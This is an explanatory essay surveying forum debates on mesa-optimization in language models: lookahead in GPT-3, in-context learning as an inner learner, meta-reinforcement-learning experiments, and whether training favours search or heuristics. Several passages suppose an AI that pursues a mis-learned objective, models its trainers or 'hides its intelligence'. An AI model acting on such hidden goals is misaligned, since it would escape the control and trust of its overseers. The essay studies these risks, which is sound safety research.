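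Maxwell seems to have the stronger argument in that exchange, since inconclusive evidence can still improve a prediction. He made the same point about lookahead in general, arguing that it doesn't have to be accurate as long as it improves the probabilities. In the cheese poem, knowing that the next line will rhyme helps even if every other word in that line is unknown.

But accepting that defence means giving up much of the original proposal. Beam search works with exact words, which become unpredictable sooner than general features such as the rhyme scheme, the topic or whether the sentence is a question. So nostalgebraist's argument is strong against a word-by-word search through ordinary prose, but weaker against other kinds of lookahead. It is also weaker where rules or skill restrict what can come next, as in a grandmaster's chess game.

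Maxwell hoped to connect the easy cases with the hard ones. A network that had learned to look a couple of words ahead might need only a small change to look much further, and this might then be useful for chess. But he suspected this would hold for a recurrent network and not for a transformer, and nostalgebraist agreed. A likely reason is that a recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can repeat a step it has already learned. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so training has to build each further step of lookahead separately.

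### Why the most probable text is often bad text

Maxwell noticed that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 didn't seem to offer beam search. He suggested that perhaps OpenAI had tried it and found that it didn't help because GPT-3 was already looking ahead internally: "In other words, GPT-3 is already mesa-optimizing". He also gave a more ordinary explanation, that beam search tends to make language models repeat themselves. In the example he quoted, a narrator worries about never being able to walk with a dog again, then repeats the worry word for word.

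People with practical experience favoured the mundane explanation. One commenter said that beam search had never worked for networks trained in this way, going back to models from 2015 that predicted one character at a time. Another objected that it was standard in early machine translation. They eventually nearly agreed that beam search works for short tasks with something like a right answer and fails for long, open-ended writing. It is still used for such short tasks. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* reports that adjusting the rule for when the search stops helps strong pretrained models translate and summarise news better.

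A commenter who had worked on language models for about eight months also described practical difficulties with beam search. It quickly settles on one typical response. It can't fairly compare texts of different lengths without an improvised correction, because every extra token lowers the score. It is also hard to tune for the full range of internet text.

*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues that the most probable text can be repetitive or otherwise degenerate even when the model makes no errors. A tiny amount of repetitive junk in the training data is enough. Suppose that one document in ten thousand is the same line of junk, and that every other document is a sensible text of 100 tokens, with about 2 bits of uncertainty per token. The junk has a probability of one in ten thousand, while a typical sensible text has a probability of only around 2⁻²⁰⁰, because the remaining probability is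 spread over so many texts. A perfect model would assign these same probabilities, so a thorough search for the most probable document would return the junk.

This evidence is about using beam search to write, but Maxwell's claim was about prediction. He thought beam search might make next-word predictions more accurate even if it produced dull text. But he also saw that the same evidence could count against his claim. If human writing regularly contains surprises, the predictable completions that beam search finds aren't very likely to be what the author wrote, and the search won't lower the loss.

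### Concepts that span many tokens

Maxwell had said it was unclear how often looking ahead improves next-word prediction. One commenter, apparently Byrnes, answered "very frequently, perhaps universally". Even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Writing most sentences and paragraphs requires some idea of how they will be laid out.

The commenter doubted that a model does this by beam search. It probably uses concepts that span many tokens, such as the cadence of a sentence, the idea it conveys or a half-finished idiom. Training would reward the model for recognising which of these it is in the middle of and for picking a word that fits. This agrees well with nostalgebraist's argument, because such concepts remain predictable after the exact words no longer are.

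Maxwell thought this sounded like learned heuristics, much like knowing which words are easy to rhyme. He had almost always used "lookahead" to mean the mesa-optimizing kind. Heuristics worried him much less because they would be harder for a network to modify and misuse for planning in an unexpected domain.

The commenter then asked whether Maxwell would call GPT a mesa-optimizer in an intermediate case, where it evaluated in parallel several directions the text might take, such as a happy or a sad ending, estimated which were most likely and chose the next word accordingly. Maxwell replied that mesa-optimization probably wasn't a yes-or-no matter, and that attention might do it in a trivial sense whenever it picks out what is relevant. He cared less about the word than about whether the ability to weigh possibilities in text would carry over to other domains. That would depend on whether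 the mechanism was more like beam search or more like a set of rules adapted to one domain.

The commenter expected it to carry over, for a reason Maxwell hadn't given. In the commenter's view, transformers succeed partly because they tend to consider several possibilities in parallel and pick the one that looks best, so they would do this in any domain they learned about. Nearly every domain is useful for predicting text, so GPT-3 probably already did something like this when asked how to fix an oil leak. It wouldn't need to build separate machinery for optimization and then apply it to language. The commenter didn't expect GPT-3 to attack the computer it ran on, because it seemed unable to string together the new insights it would need to understand its own situation.

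Byrnes described this idea more fully in his post on transformers. He suggested that the brain understands things by letting many small models of the world compete to explain what it perceives, and that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process. One layer of the network might correspond to one round of the competition. In 2023 he added a note to the post telling readers not to assume he still agreed with it.

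Whether the happy-or-sad case involves search depends on a detail that the exchange passed over. Suppose the model gives a happy ending 70% and a sad one 30%, and that "smiled" has a 10% chance of coming next in a story with a happy ending and a 2% chance in a sad one. The best prediction for "smiled" uses both:

0.7 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.02 = 0.076

The model here takes two possible futures into account without selecting one, and selecting one would make its predictions worse on average. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches for the candidates that score highest. A model that weights every possibility by its probability doesn't fit that definition, even though it plainly takes account of where the text might go. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate makes more sense where the author did the same, as with the grandmaster's best move.

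### Maxwell's two fixes

Maxwell proposed two ways to remove the incentive for lookahead. The simpler one was to train on a different task, such as the one used for Google's BERT model, which learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. If the masked word is "marigold", the input already includes the next line, which ends in "old", so the model doesn't need to work out a rhyme in advance. Some incentive would remain, for instance when the masked word is a strong player's chess move.

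Maxwell thought that this kind of training might produce better writing, because a model that fills gaps can revise. After designing an aircraft's wings, such a model could go back and change the engine to suit them, whereas a model that writes from left to right can only fit the wings to the engine. He imagined keeping a population of drafts, which the model would mutate and recombine until one was good enough. The commenter with eight months' experience suspected that the less a model practises predicting with all later text hidden, the harder it is to get good writing out of it, and doubted that BERT's training would by itself teach a model to edit efficiently.

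Maxwell himself raised a different objection, that a program that breeds and selects drafts is still optimizing, and the system as a whole could still come up with devious plans. He answered that an external search for plausible text is easier to understand than a hidden mesa-objective, and that people can adjust the search's strength without retraining the model.

The other fix was to keep next-word training but block the updates that lead towards lookahead. Before each update, the trainers would run the amplified model. If the amplified model gave the actual next word a higher probability than the naive model did, they would skip the update, as they would for "marigold". Maxwell noted that Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "stunting" in his book *Superintelligence*.

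He considered several refinements. Trainers could penalise the model for agreeing with beam search, but then the model might learn to run a beam search internally to avoid its answer. They could instead balance the updates so that the average movement towards the amplified model's predictions was zero, which would also waste less training. Because beam search is only one way to look ahead, the last and vaguest version would train a separate system to find whatever kind of lookahead helped most, then balance the updates against that.

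Maxwell conceded that the whole approach might miss optimization that doesn't resemble lookahead. For example, a model reading about a newly discovered animal might predict the description better if it worked out what such an animal would be like, perhaps with something like a genetic algorithm. The experienced commenter expected that if trainers ruled out whatever matches beam search, the model would learn another kind of lookahead, because any objective that rewards better predictions will reward lookahead in some form.

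The skipping rule also blocks harmless updates, because it skips an update whenever beam search did better on that word, whatever the update would have taught the model. In the poem, it would stop the model from learning that "marigold" is easy to rhyme, which is the kind of harmless heuristic that Maxwell preferred.

Krueger thought that stopping mesa-optimization completely would be extremely hard, and didn't think it necessary. He worried about internal lookahead only if it considered things outside the intended software, such as the hardware or its users. He preferred to manage the model's incentives, for instance by training it on a fixed dataset so that it learns little about its physical surroundings and has no reason to control them. Maxwell was less optimistic, because training is partly a matter of chance and a competent optimizer with slightly wrong aims may lie close to one with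 the right aims. He preferred to catch or starve optimizers while they were still incompetent.

Neither the experienced commenter nor Maxwell had a test case. The commenter suggested deliberately creating a situation that produces a mesa-optimizer, to see whether the fixes would prevent it. Maxwell proposed training a GPT-style network to list cities in the order of the shortest route that visits them all, using maps on which always going to the nearest city gives a poor route. He suspected that GPT would use heuristics wherever they worked, so he thought the best test would be a problem with too little structure for heuristics to work.

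## The argument that few-shot learning was already an inner learner

A model like GPT-3 can pick up a task from its prompt while its weights stay frozen. If the text so far reads "4 → 8, 10 → 20, 7 →", a good continuation is "14", although the prompt doesn't state the rule. The first pair could mean either adding four or doubling, and the second pair shows that the rule is doubling.

In August 2020, David Krueger wrote that GPT-3's few-shot learning "looks like mesa-optimization". Gradient descent, itself a learning process, seemed to have produced a network with a second learning process inside. If so, people could study what GPT-3 was already doing instead of speculating about what GPT-N might contain.

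### How many steps an inner learner needs

Maxwell objected that GPT-3's 96 layers leave little room for the many small steps that most optimization algorithms take. Krueger answered that some methods for meta-learning, which means training a system to learn new tasks quickly, need only one gradient step. MAML, a well-known example, trains a model's starting weights so that one or a few steps of gradient descent are enough for a new task.

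The doubling prompt shows how much one step can do. Suppose an inner learner predicts the second number of each pair as w times the first, and starts with w = 0. For the pairs 4 → 8 and 10 → 20, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes w by

η · (4 · 8 + 10 · 20) = 232η

where η is the step size. If η is 1/116, w becomes 2 and the prediction for 7 is 14. This is an easy case, with a single adjustable number and a step size that suits the prompt. Harder tasks would take more steps, but 96 layers leave room for several. Later experiments tested whether transformers really do something like this.

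Krueger's answer shows that limited depth doesn't rule out an inner optimizer, but the optimizer in this example is very modest. Its objective is to fit two pairs of numbers, and it lasts only as long as the prompt. Maxwell's objection still largely applies to the long searches through plans that people were worried about.

### A network that kept learning after training

The same month, Adam Scholl posted *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms*, which drew the forum's attention to a reinforcement learning experiment that Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, had discussed in an interview. He and his colleagues had published the experiment in 2018, with Jane Wang as first author, as *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*.

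Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandit tasks. In a simple version, the network repeatedly chooses between two levers that give a reward with different probabilities. The probabilities stay fixed for one episode of many pulls, then change for the next. The network is recurrent, so it carries a running state from pull to pull, and its input includes its last choice and the reward that followed.

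After training the network for many episodes, the researchers froze its weights and gave it new levers. It tried both, then settled on the better one, and did about as well as standard algorithms designed for the problem. Any information about the new levers had to be in its running state, because nothing else could change.

Another experiment tested what kind of learner the trained network was. The network chose between two actions, each of which usually led to one place and occasionally to the other, and each place had its own chance of a reward. A model-free learner, which only tracks which actions were followed by reward, tends to repeat an action that ended in one. A model-based learner also considers where each action usually leads. If a reward follows an unusual transition, it chooses the other action next time, because that action leads to the rewarding place more often. The algorithm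 that trained the network was model-free, but the trained network behaved like a model-based learner.

Wang and colleagues expected inner learning to emerge when reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on a series of related tasks. They suggested that the brain works this way too, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex until it can learn quickly through its own activity. Scholl found this significant because humans are the only existing example of a highly competent general learner. If humans have a learner inside a learner, future AI systems might well have one too.

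It is odd, though, that training would build a learner inside the network when the training algorithm is already a learner. Abram Demski, a researcher who often wrote about the theory of agents, suggested two reasons. The outer algorithm might get rewards so rarely that an inner one with more frequent feedback of its own would learn faster, or the outer algorithm's learning rate might be too low for the task. Another commenter did not find this puzzling, because a specialised algorithm can be far more efficient than a general one. OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, used a recurrent network that adapted to an unfamiliar hand much faster than its training algorithm could have. The same network would be useless for playing a video game, but the training algorithm would still work.

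### Shah's reply: this is what a good policy does

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the forum had mistaken a basic fact of reinforcement learning for a discovery. An agent must remember which lever gave rewards to do well on a bandit task, and reinforcement learning often finds policies that do well, so a trained network will base its choices on what it has seen. Shah saw no difference in principle between this and a Pong-playing network looking at where the ball is before it moves the paddle.

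He accepted that one could describe the result as a learned learning algorithm, but he objected to treating it as news. He wrote that if "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the paper was "~zero evidence" for it.

A small bandit task shows what he meant. Suppose one lever wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, and a coin toss before each episode decides which is which. A policy without memory wins half the time on average. A policy that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss pulls the better lever 75% of the time from the second pull on, so it then wins 0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

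The best policy needs to store only one number, a score. It adds one for every win on the left lever or loss on the right, and subtracts one for every loss on the left or win on the right. Each added point triples the odds that the left lever is the better one, so a score of +3 means odds of 27 to 1. The policy pulls left when the score is positive and right when it is negative, and its win rate approaches 75%. It learns as well as anything could with frozen weights, even though it only keeps a tally and checks the sign.

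Scholl wasn't satisfied, since the researchers had published on machine learning before and had still found the result novel. He also couldn't see how a similar network trained by OpenAI could quickly find its way through mazes without doing something one could reasonably call searching. He had started joking that he was a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent system produced by deep reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition.

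The model-based result is better evidence for Scholl's view than the bandit results are, since a network that planned ahead would behave that way. But a network that had learned the rule "if a reward follows an unusual transition, switch" would behave the same way. Shah seems right that we can't distinguish the two by their behaviour in the training environment.

Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization. This puzzled Scholl, because the 2019 paper had called this line of work the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since a result can be the closest known example and still reveal nothing about the algorithm inside the model.

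Another participant, Vaniver, pointed out that few-shot learning might matter even without search, because some safety assurances rely on a system being unable to do certain things. Those assurances are weaker if the system can acquire abilities while it runs.

### Search, control and degrees of learning

Demski's post *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* came out a few days after Scholl's. A commenter, Nevan Wichers, had said that nothing in the experiment showed a search, and Demski used this point to distinguish two kinds of inner optimizer.

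Abram Demski had already distinguished selection from control in a 2019 post, *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can generate candidates, evaluate them and keep the best, like someone who tries on several coats before buying one. A control process has to act as events unfold, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing alternatives. The definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only selection. A controller need not represent its objective anywhere, so an observer may have to infer the objective from the controller's behavior.

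Demski thought the bandit work gave a reason to doubt that a network full of thermostat-like rules is less dangerous than one that plans, because a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and behave cleverly whether or not it searches. If the algorithm is also model-based, it might eventually model the people who train it.

Demski then asked why people saw continued improvement with frozen weights as a sign of inner optimization in a reinforcement learner but not in GPT-3. One possible reason, which he dismissed as "completely spurious", was that text prediction sounds harmless while reinforcement learning sounds like something an agent does. A better reason was that GPT-3 may only have a very good model of text, with no separate learner inside.

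His example was a weather forecaster. If rain always lasts two days, a model that has seen one wet day will predict another, and nobody would call that learning. If longer wet spells are more likely to continue, the model's forecasts of rain get better with every wet day it sees, which begins to look like learning from examples. If the patterns also change over time, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in a repeating cycle, the model has to work out from recent days which pattern currently holds. Its forecasting then resembles a general learning algorithm, although it has only learned how the weather behaves.

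Nostalgebraist had made a similar point about arithmetic, arguing that the examples in a prompt probably help GPT-3 recognise that the text is about addition, rather than teach it to add, which it had already learned in training. Demski called this "task location".

The doubling prompt fits this description well. Suppose that after "4 → 8" a model gives doubling a probability of 60% and adding four 40%. Its prediction for the next answer combines the two:

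P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(rule | prompt) · P(answer | rule, prompt)

After "10 →", it therefore gives "20" a probability of 60% and "14" a probability of 40%. When "20" appears, the model's loss is log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits. Only doubling fits both pairs, so the model is nearly certain of the third answer, and its loss is close to zero. Performance has improved with examples, but the model has only applied the rules of probability to tasks it already knew.

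Demski leaned towards thinking there was a real difference between locating a task and learning one, although he found it hard to apply. For example, GPT-3 could write parodies of Harry Potter in the style of other authors. It drew heavily on what it had already learned about the books and the authors, but the task was new, and it needed very little demonstration. A commenter thought the difference was one of degree rather than kind, like that between warm and hot water.

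Demski saw the lack of a sharp boundary between locating tasks and learning them as a reason to worry. If learning in context comes in degrees, larger models will probably do more of it. A system that learns on the fly can depart further from its training data than one that only locates tasks, including by competently pursuing a wrong objective.

He had first called the bandit result significant evidence that mesa-optimizers were common. After Shah's criticism, he changed the post to call it only a small amount of evidence. He kept his higher estimate of the chance that inner alignment problems would occur, because thinking about the scale had changed his mind more than the experiment had. Shah found the idea of a scale reasonable and wasn't sure how else one could think about it.

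Demski's extrapolation supports the claim that larger models will learn more in context, but it doesn't show that they will acquire an objective of their own. A model that needs fewer examples is a more flexible predictor, and something further would have to direct that flexibility towards an aim other than prediction. Shah made a similar distinction when he discussed GPT-3's results. He took them as support for networks learning to "reason generally", but not for networks searching in pursuit of a mesa-objective.

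### Whether rereading can replace memory

Wang and colleagues' network kept what it had learned in a running state, which they considered one of the conditions for inner learning. GPT-3 has no such state and processes its text again for each prediction, but Demski saw no reason why this should matter if GPT-3 could do the same things.

Gwern Branwen agreed. A recurrent network's state is a compressed summary of what it has seen, so a large and deep enough network with access to the whole history can compute anything the state would have contained. Meta-learning depends on access to the past, so GPT-3 with a one-token context could not do it, and neither could a recurrent network without its state.

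Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that this holds only if computation is unlimited. Her counterexample was a game for two players:

1. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits, x.
2. Player B announces a string y, and then a string z.
3. If y is not equal to f(z), A gets the full reward of 1. If it is, A gets the fraction of bits on which x and z agree.

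Here f is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. B wants A's reward to be low, so B should pick z at random so that A can't guess it, announce y = f(z), and then announce z. A will then match only about half the bits.

A recurrent network can play this way by keeping z in its state while it announces y. A transformer has only the history, which then contains y but not z, so it would have to reverse f to announce the right z. If the strings are 100 bits long, trying every possibility could take about 10³⁰ attempts.

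Kosoy soon saw a way around this. If the input also contains the random bits that B uses, the transformer can read them again and recompute z. Branwen had meanwhile asked where the recurrent network was getting its randomness, since such networks are usually deterministic, which makes their state a function of the history. They argued for some time about whether training could handle random inputs, but Kosoy had already conceded the main point, that transformers are no worse in this respect.

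Later theory suggests that rereading can even be an advantage. A state of fixed size can't hold unlimited text, so a recurrent network may have discarded a detail it later needs. By 2025, Wen, Dang and Lyu had identified retrieval from the context as the recurrent network's main bottleneck in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*. A transformer's memory grows in proportion to the length of the input, while a recurrent network's stays constant, and some transformers can solve problems that no recurrent network can.

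Branwen's argument needs the network to be deep enough, so Maxwell's objection still applies to any learning that takes a long series of updates, each depending on the one before. A recurrent network can make those updates one at a time as it reads.

Another participant noted a practical difference, that GPT-3 doesn't control its history but a recurrent network would control its memory. This is plainly true in pretraining. When generating text, however, a model could leave itself notes, but only where readers can see them.

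### What "learning" could mean within one step

Hubinger went further than Demski. He wrote that he had long held that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers", meaning that it met the conditions under which he expected training to favour them.

He gave a third reason why an inner learner might appear. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from an action only after the model has taken it and received a reward. If acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself.

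Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, disputed this in comments collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. Trainers can update the weights after every observation, and he suspected that a recurrent network would develop an inner learner even then. He explained that weights are poorly suited to recording what has happened during an episode. Gradient descent changes them in small steps, and the weights that would encode the right tally for a bandit might be far from the current ones, whereas a running state can change to anything at once.

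Mikulik also suggested that they stop using the word "learning", or use it only for changes to the weights. Hubinger said he had kept the word vague on purpose, and restated the argument without it. If any efficient, near-optimal policy has to perform some operation f, then either the model or the training algorithm must perform it. The training algorithm can't, because it updates the model only after the model has acted, so the model must perform f.

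Mikulik accepted the logic but couldn't see how f could be learning, because he took learning to mean a lasting change. A lasting change affects the model's next step, and by then gradient descent could already have made the same change. For Hubinger's argument to work, the learning would have to begin and end within a single step. Mikulik asked for an example of a task that required this.

Hubinger gave language modelling as an example, because a model has to learn from the prompt what someone is trying to do in order to predict what they will write next. Mikulik called this a "good point" and gave a harder case, in which a future GPT reads new mathematical definitions and then writes original proofs about them. He agreed that such a model learns in the everyday sense, but not that it must contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which was the discussion's original topic.

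Hubinger's example is stronger than either of them pointed out, because training updates a language model's weights only after the model has processed a whole passage. Gradient descent cannot update the model between a definition on the first page and a proof on the second, so the definition can help predict the proof only if the forward pass connects them.

But the argument shows only that the model performs whatever operation the task requires, not that the task requires search. Hubinger needed the operation to be search, since he told Mikulik elsewhere that he used "mesa-optimizer" for something that mechanistically implements search. He would probably count humans, though not as a central example, and probably wouldn't count a collection of heuristics unless they guided some planning process. In the doubling prompt, f could be a weighted sum over two known rules rather than a search.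 After Anthropic's work on attention heads that find and continue earlier patterns in a text, Mikulik remarked that a fairly simple mechanism might drive every kind of in-context learning.

### A definition without search

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski argued that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search, because systems can reach the same result in very different ways. To find the x that minimizes x² − 6x, one program might try thousands of values and keep the best. Another might use calculus, set 2x − 6 to zero and get 3 directly. A third might look up the answer in a table. If the answer is a harmful action, it does the same harm however the system found it.

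Kosoy had earlier shown Demski that the line between searching and remembering is also hard to draw in theory. Demski had supposed that a minimal circuit, the smallest circuit that can do a given task, would never search and would instead store something like a compressed list of a search's results. Kosoy replied that a circuit of size about T · log T can imitate a program that runs for T steps. A search that takes a million steps would therefore need roughly 20 million components, while a full table of answers for every 30-bit input would need over a billion entries. Demski accepted that a minimal circuit would run a search whenever that took less space than storing the answers.

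Demski proposed the term "mesa-controller" for any system that effectively steers towards an objective other than the intended one, with or without search. He considered the objection that systems without search are less dangerous. A planner with the wrong goal will work out how to pursue it in new situations, but a network of memorised responses is effective only where training made it so, and it is hard to see why training would teach it to effectively pursue a goal it wasn't trained on. Demski answered that being less dangerous would make these systems an easier case of the same problem, and would not be a reason to exclude them from its definition.

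Shah and Mikulik had reached a similar position in an earlier discussion of whether the term "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow. Shah distinguished three worries, from the broadest to the most specific:

- The system generalises badly in some arbitrary way.
- It generalises in a way that makes it sensible to describe it as pursuing a goal, and the goal is the wrong one.
- It contains an explicit search algorithm, a world model and a utility function.

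He thought that readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about the last, and wanted them to worry about the second. Mikulik basically agreed. He thought the paper's main claim was that a system's own goals can differ from what its training rewarded, and he was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers in the strict sense.

A commenter on *Gradations* pointed out that under the broader definition, where a mesa-controller is anything that acts effectively, the term seems to mean no more than "capable". Demski replied that he wanted the term to pick out competent policies that are not myopic, meaning that they are directed in some way at more than the immediate step. A system that only ever tries to answer the current question didn't seem to him like a controller, even if its answers were bad. He wasn't sure which sense of "myopic" he needed.

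In-context learning doesn't meet this narrower standard by itself. Demski thought GPT-3 was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence" in small ways, for example by continuing a misspelled prompt with more misspellings. A commenter answered that these are spelling predictions, not spelling mistakes, for a system whose goal is prediction. Demski agreed that the training objective differs from what users would find most helpful. The misspellings are also in-context learning, because the model infers how the writer spells from a few sentences, much as it infers a doubling rule from two pairs of numbers.

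## Whether training favours compact search or cheap heuristics

Even if predicting text well requires something that works like planning, a network might do it with a huge collection of learned rules, each useful in a few situations, rather than with a search that compares alternatives. Whether gradient descent would produce the rules or the search depends largely on what kind of simplicity it favours.

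### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that search has the advantage of being compact. Some tasks call for a very complicated policy, meaning a response for every situation. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it should favour a compressed version of the policy, and a search procedure can be one. A network that uses search stores an objective and a method for finding responses that score well on it, then works out each response as needed.

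Their example is a single long maze. Writing down a path with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that explores any maze and backs out of dead ends might take 2,000. Training that selected for short programs could then produce a network that solves every maze after seeing only one. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them. A network that has to learn random labels, by contrast, has no pattern to compress.

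The paper also argued that varied tasks favour search, and gave a toy model to show why. It measures optimization in bits, each of which is enough to halve the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply P bits in all, and that the task comes in N versions that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search while it runs uses up f(x) of the training bits. Training has to divide the rest among the N versions, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever version it meets. Each version therefore gets

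(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose training supplies P = 100,000 bits of optimization, and building each bit of search uses 1,000 of them. With ten versions of the task, training alone gives each version 10,000 bits, and adding a 20-bit search lowers that total to 8,020. With 10,000 versions, training alone gives each version only 10 bits, and the same search raises the total to 28. With these numbers, adding search increases the total for each version only when there are more than 1,000 versions.

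Hubinger and colleagues warned that the model makes many questionable assumptions. For text, the most doubtful is probably that every version needs a completely distinct policy, since recipes and court judgments share the same grammar. A footnote also limits x, because a network can do only so much computation when it runs. Much of the later dispute was in effect about how low that limit is.

### How a language model fits the 2019 conditions

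The same paper listed features of the task and of the training process that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. A model like GPT-3 has some of them:

| Condition | Expected effect on search | A model like GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied task, mostly new situations | Favours it | Yes, text covers almost every subject |
| Complex policy with common high-level structure | Favours it | Probably, for some kinds of text |
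| People in the task or behind the data | Favours it | Yes, people wrote the text |
| Narrow, restricted task | Disfavours it | No |
| Large capacity | Makes it easier to find | Yes, but with less need to compress |
| A path of small improvements leading to it | Necessary | Unknown |
| Bias towards simple solutions | Favours it | Yes, in some sense of "simple" |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it | Not a penalty, but a fixed limit |
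| Information funnel | Favours it | No |
| Memory that carries over between steps | Favours it | Partly, by rereading the text |
| Search that programmers built in | Reduces the need for it | No |

Text meets the conditions on the task about as well as anything could, but gradient descent meets the conditions on the training process much less well. One of these is an information funnel, a narrow channel between what the outer process selects and the system that results. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's detailed structure only indirectly, and this favours a compact design. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such funnel.

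The need for a path of small improvements may be a bigger obstacle. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until a good part of it is in place. Training could therefore miss an excellent search procedure if the partial versions predict badly.

Hubinger and colleagues were themselves cautious about the compression argument. They thought a mesa-optimizer more plausible if training looked for the program with the shortest source code, but found it "less clear" how far realistic training would favour one. They also noted that developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, so it is generally better for training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind a network of finely tuned heuristics. In their view, penalizing description length would favour mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time would disfavour them. They conjectured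 that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

### Vendrov's compute budget

In August 2022, in a discussion of what an AI would learn if people rewarded it for making them smile, John Wentworth made the compression argument more forcefully. He thought the argument could probably rule out a network made up only of rules triggered by particular situations, because a search with a simple objective would be much more compact. Ivan Vendrov agreed at first, at least for training on a very wide range of tasks, but then changed his mind and explained why in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022).

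He objected to using description length to measure simplicity, because it depends only on the length of a program's code, not its running time. A program that answers in a millisecond and one that takes trillions of years are equally simple by this measure if their code is equally long.

Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, a joke sorting algorithm that shuffles a list at random, checks whether the items are in order, and repeats until they are. This is a search in the strict sense, because each shuffle is a candidate and the check is the objective. Vendrov suspected that bogosort has the shortest description of any sorting procedure. But it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average to sort 20 different numbers. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves, takes more code but never needs more than 69 comparisons to sort the same numbers.

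Human programmers tend to prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. With gradient descent, by contrast, the network's design fixes the amount of computation before training starts. Vendrov imagined a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits, and there is no benefit to using less computation than they allow. But every candidate that a search evaluates takes up computation and memory that a better set of rules could have used, so training favours search only if it improves the answer more than those rules would.

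Maxwell's proposed test, listing cities in the order of the shortest route, can show the trade-off. Suppose a text gives the distances between eight towns and says which one to start from. The other seven can follow in 7! = 5,040 different orders, each with seven legs. The network may take at most 100 steps, where a step means reading one distance or recalling one stored answer. The success rates for the first two methods below are invented:

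| Method | Steps needed | Right with no limit | Right within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup: recall the answer if the map was in the training text | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Heuristic: always go to the nearest town not yet visited | 28 | 40% | 40% |
| Search: add up every order and keep the shortest | 35,280 | 100% | 0.3% |

The search is by far the shortest program here that is always right, so selecting for the shortest exact program would favour it over an enormous table of answers. But in 100 steps it can evaluate only 14 of the 5,040 orders, which will hardly ever include the best one. Gradient descent would do much better with the nearest-town rule, which also leaves 72 steps for correcting its most common mistakes.

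With five towns, though, there are only 24 orders of four legs each, so the search needs 96 steps and always finds the best route. The budget is enough for small searches. A real network can also add up many routes in parallel. With 100 million multiply-adds, a single layer of Vendrov's imagined network could in principle score every order for 11 towns. GPT-3 performs around 1.8 billion per layer for each token, which would be enough for just one more town.

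A participant in the original discussion added that a single forward pass cannot loop. A search program is short largely because it can repeat a step that is written only once. Because a transformer's layers don't share weights, a search that takes ten rounds may need ten copies of the same step. Its description would then be much longer than the compression argument requires.

Vendrov attached several caveats to his conclusion:

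- The argument covers only search, so training might still favour thermostat-like control.
- In tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, heuristics save little or nothing. The bias towards simplicity could then be decisive, and a network would learn to search.
- Evolution did select for short descriptions, because of the limited size of the genome, so human brains are weak evidence about gradient descent. Future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for instance if many separate machines had to train a network over slow connections.

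Vendrov also speculated that if the danger lies in search with simple, brittle objectives, a network trained from start to finish by gradient descent might be safer than an AI that writes ordinary code, because the code would share human programmers' preference for search. This runs against a common view in AI safety that small, readable programs are safer than large opaque networks. Short programs can be very hard to predict. One of his examples is the 3n + 1 procedure, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. His conclusion depends on search being more dangerous than control. Vendrov's intuition was that search is more dangerous at any given level of ability, because it seems more brittle and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations, but he thought both could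 be lethal in extremely capable systems.

### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Wentworth replied within days in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He thought people who doubted that networks would learn to search were picturing "babble and prune", which means proposing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. He agreed that this method is usually too inefficient for training to favour, but said people don't plan this way.

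Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the constraints instead of imagining a thousand trips and comparing them. Free time is scarce, so the planner checks the calendar first. Frozen food has to go home straight away, which suggests going at the end of the day. Each constraint rules out many plans at once. The choice of store can wait because there are plenty, and the planner fills in details such as the exact route later.

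Wentworth used "general-purpose search" to mean any process that takes any of a fairly wide range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. People can evidently do this. He described an acquaintance whose work had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbours' complaints about a party, and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. She or he had done most of these tasks only once, but did them reasonably well.

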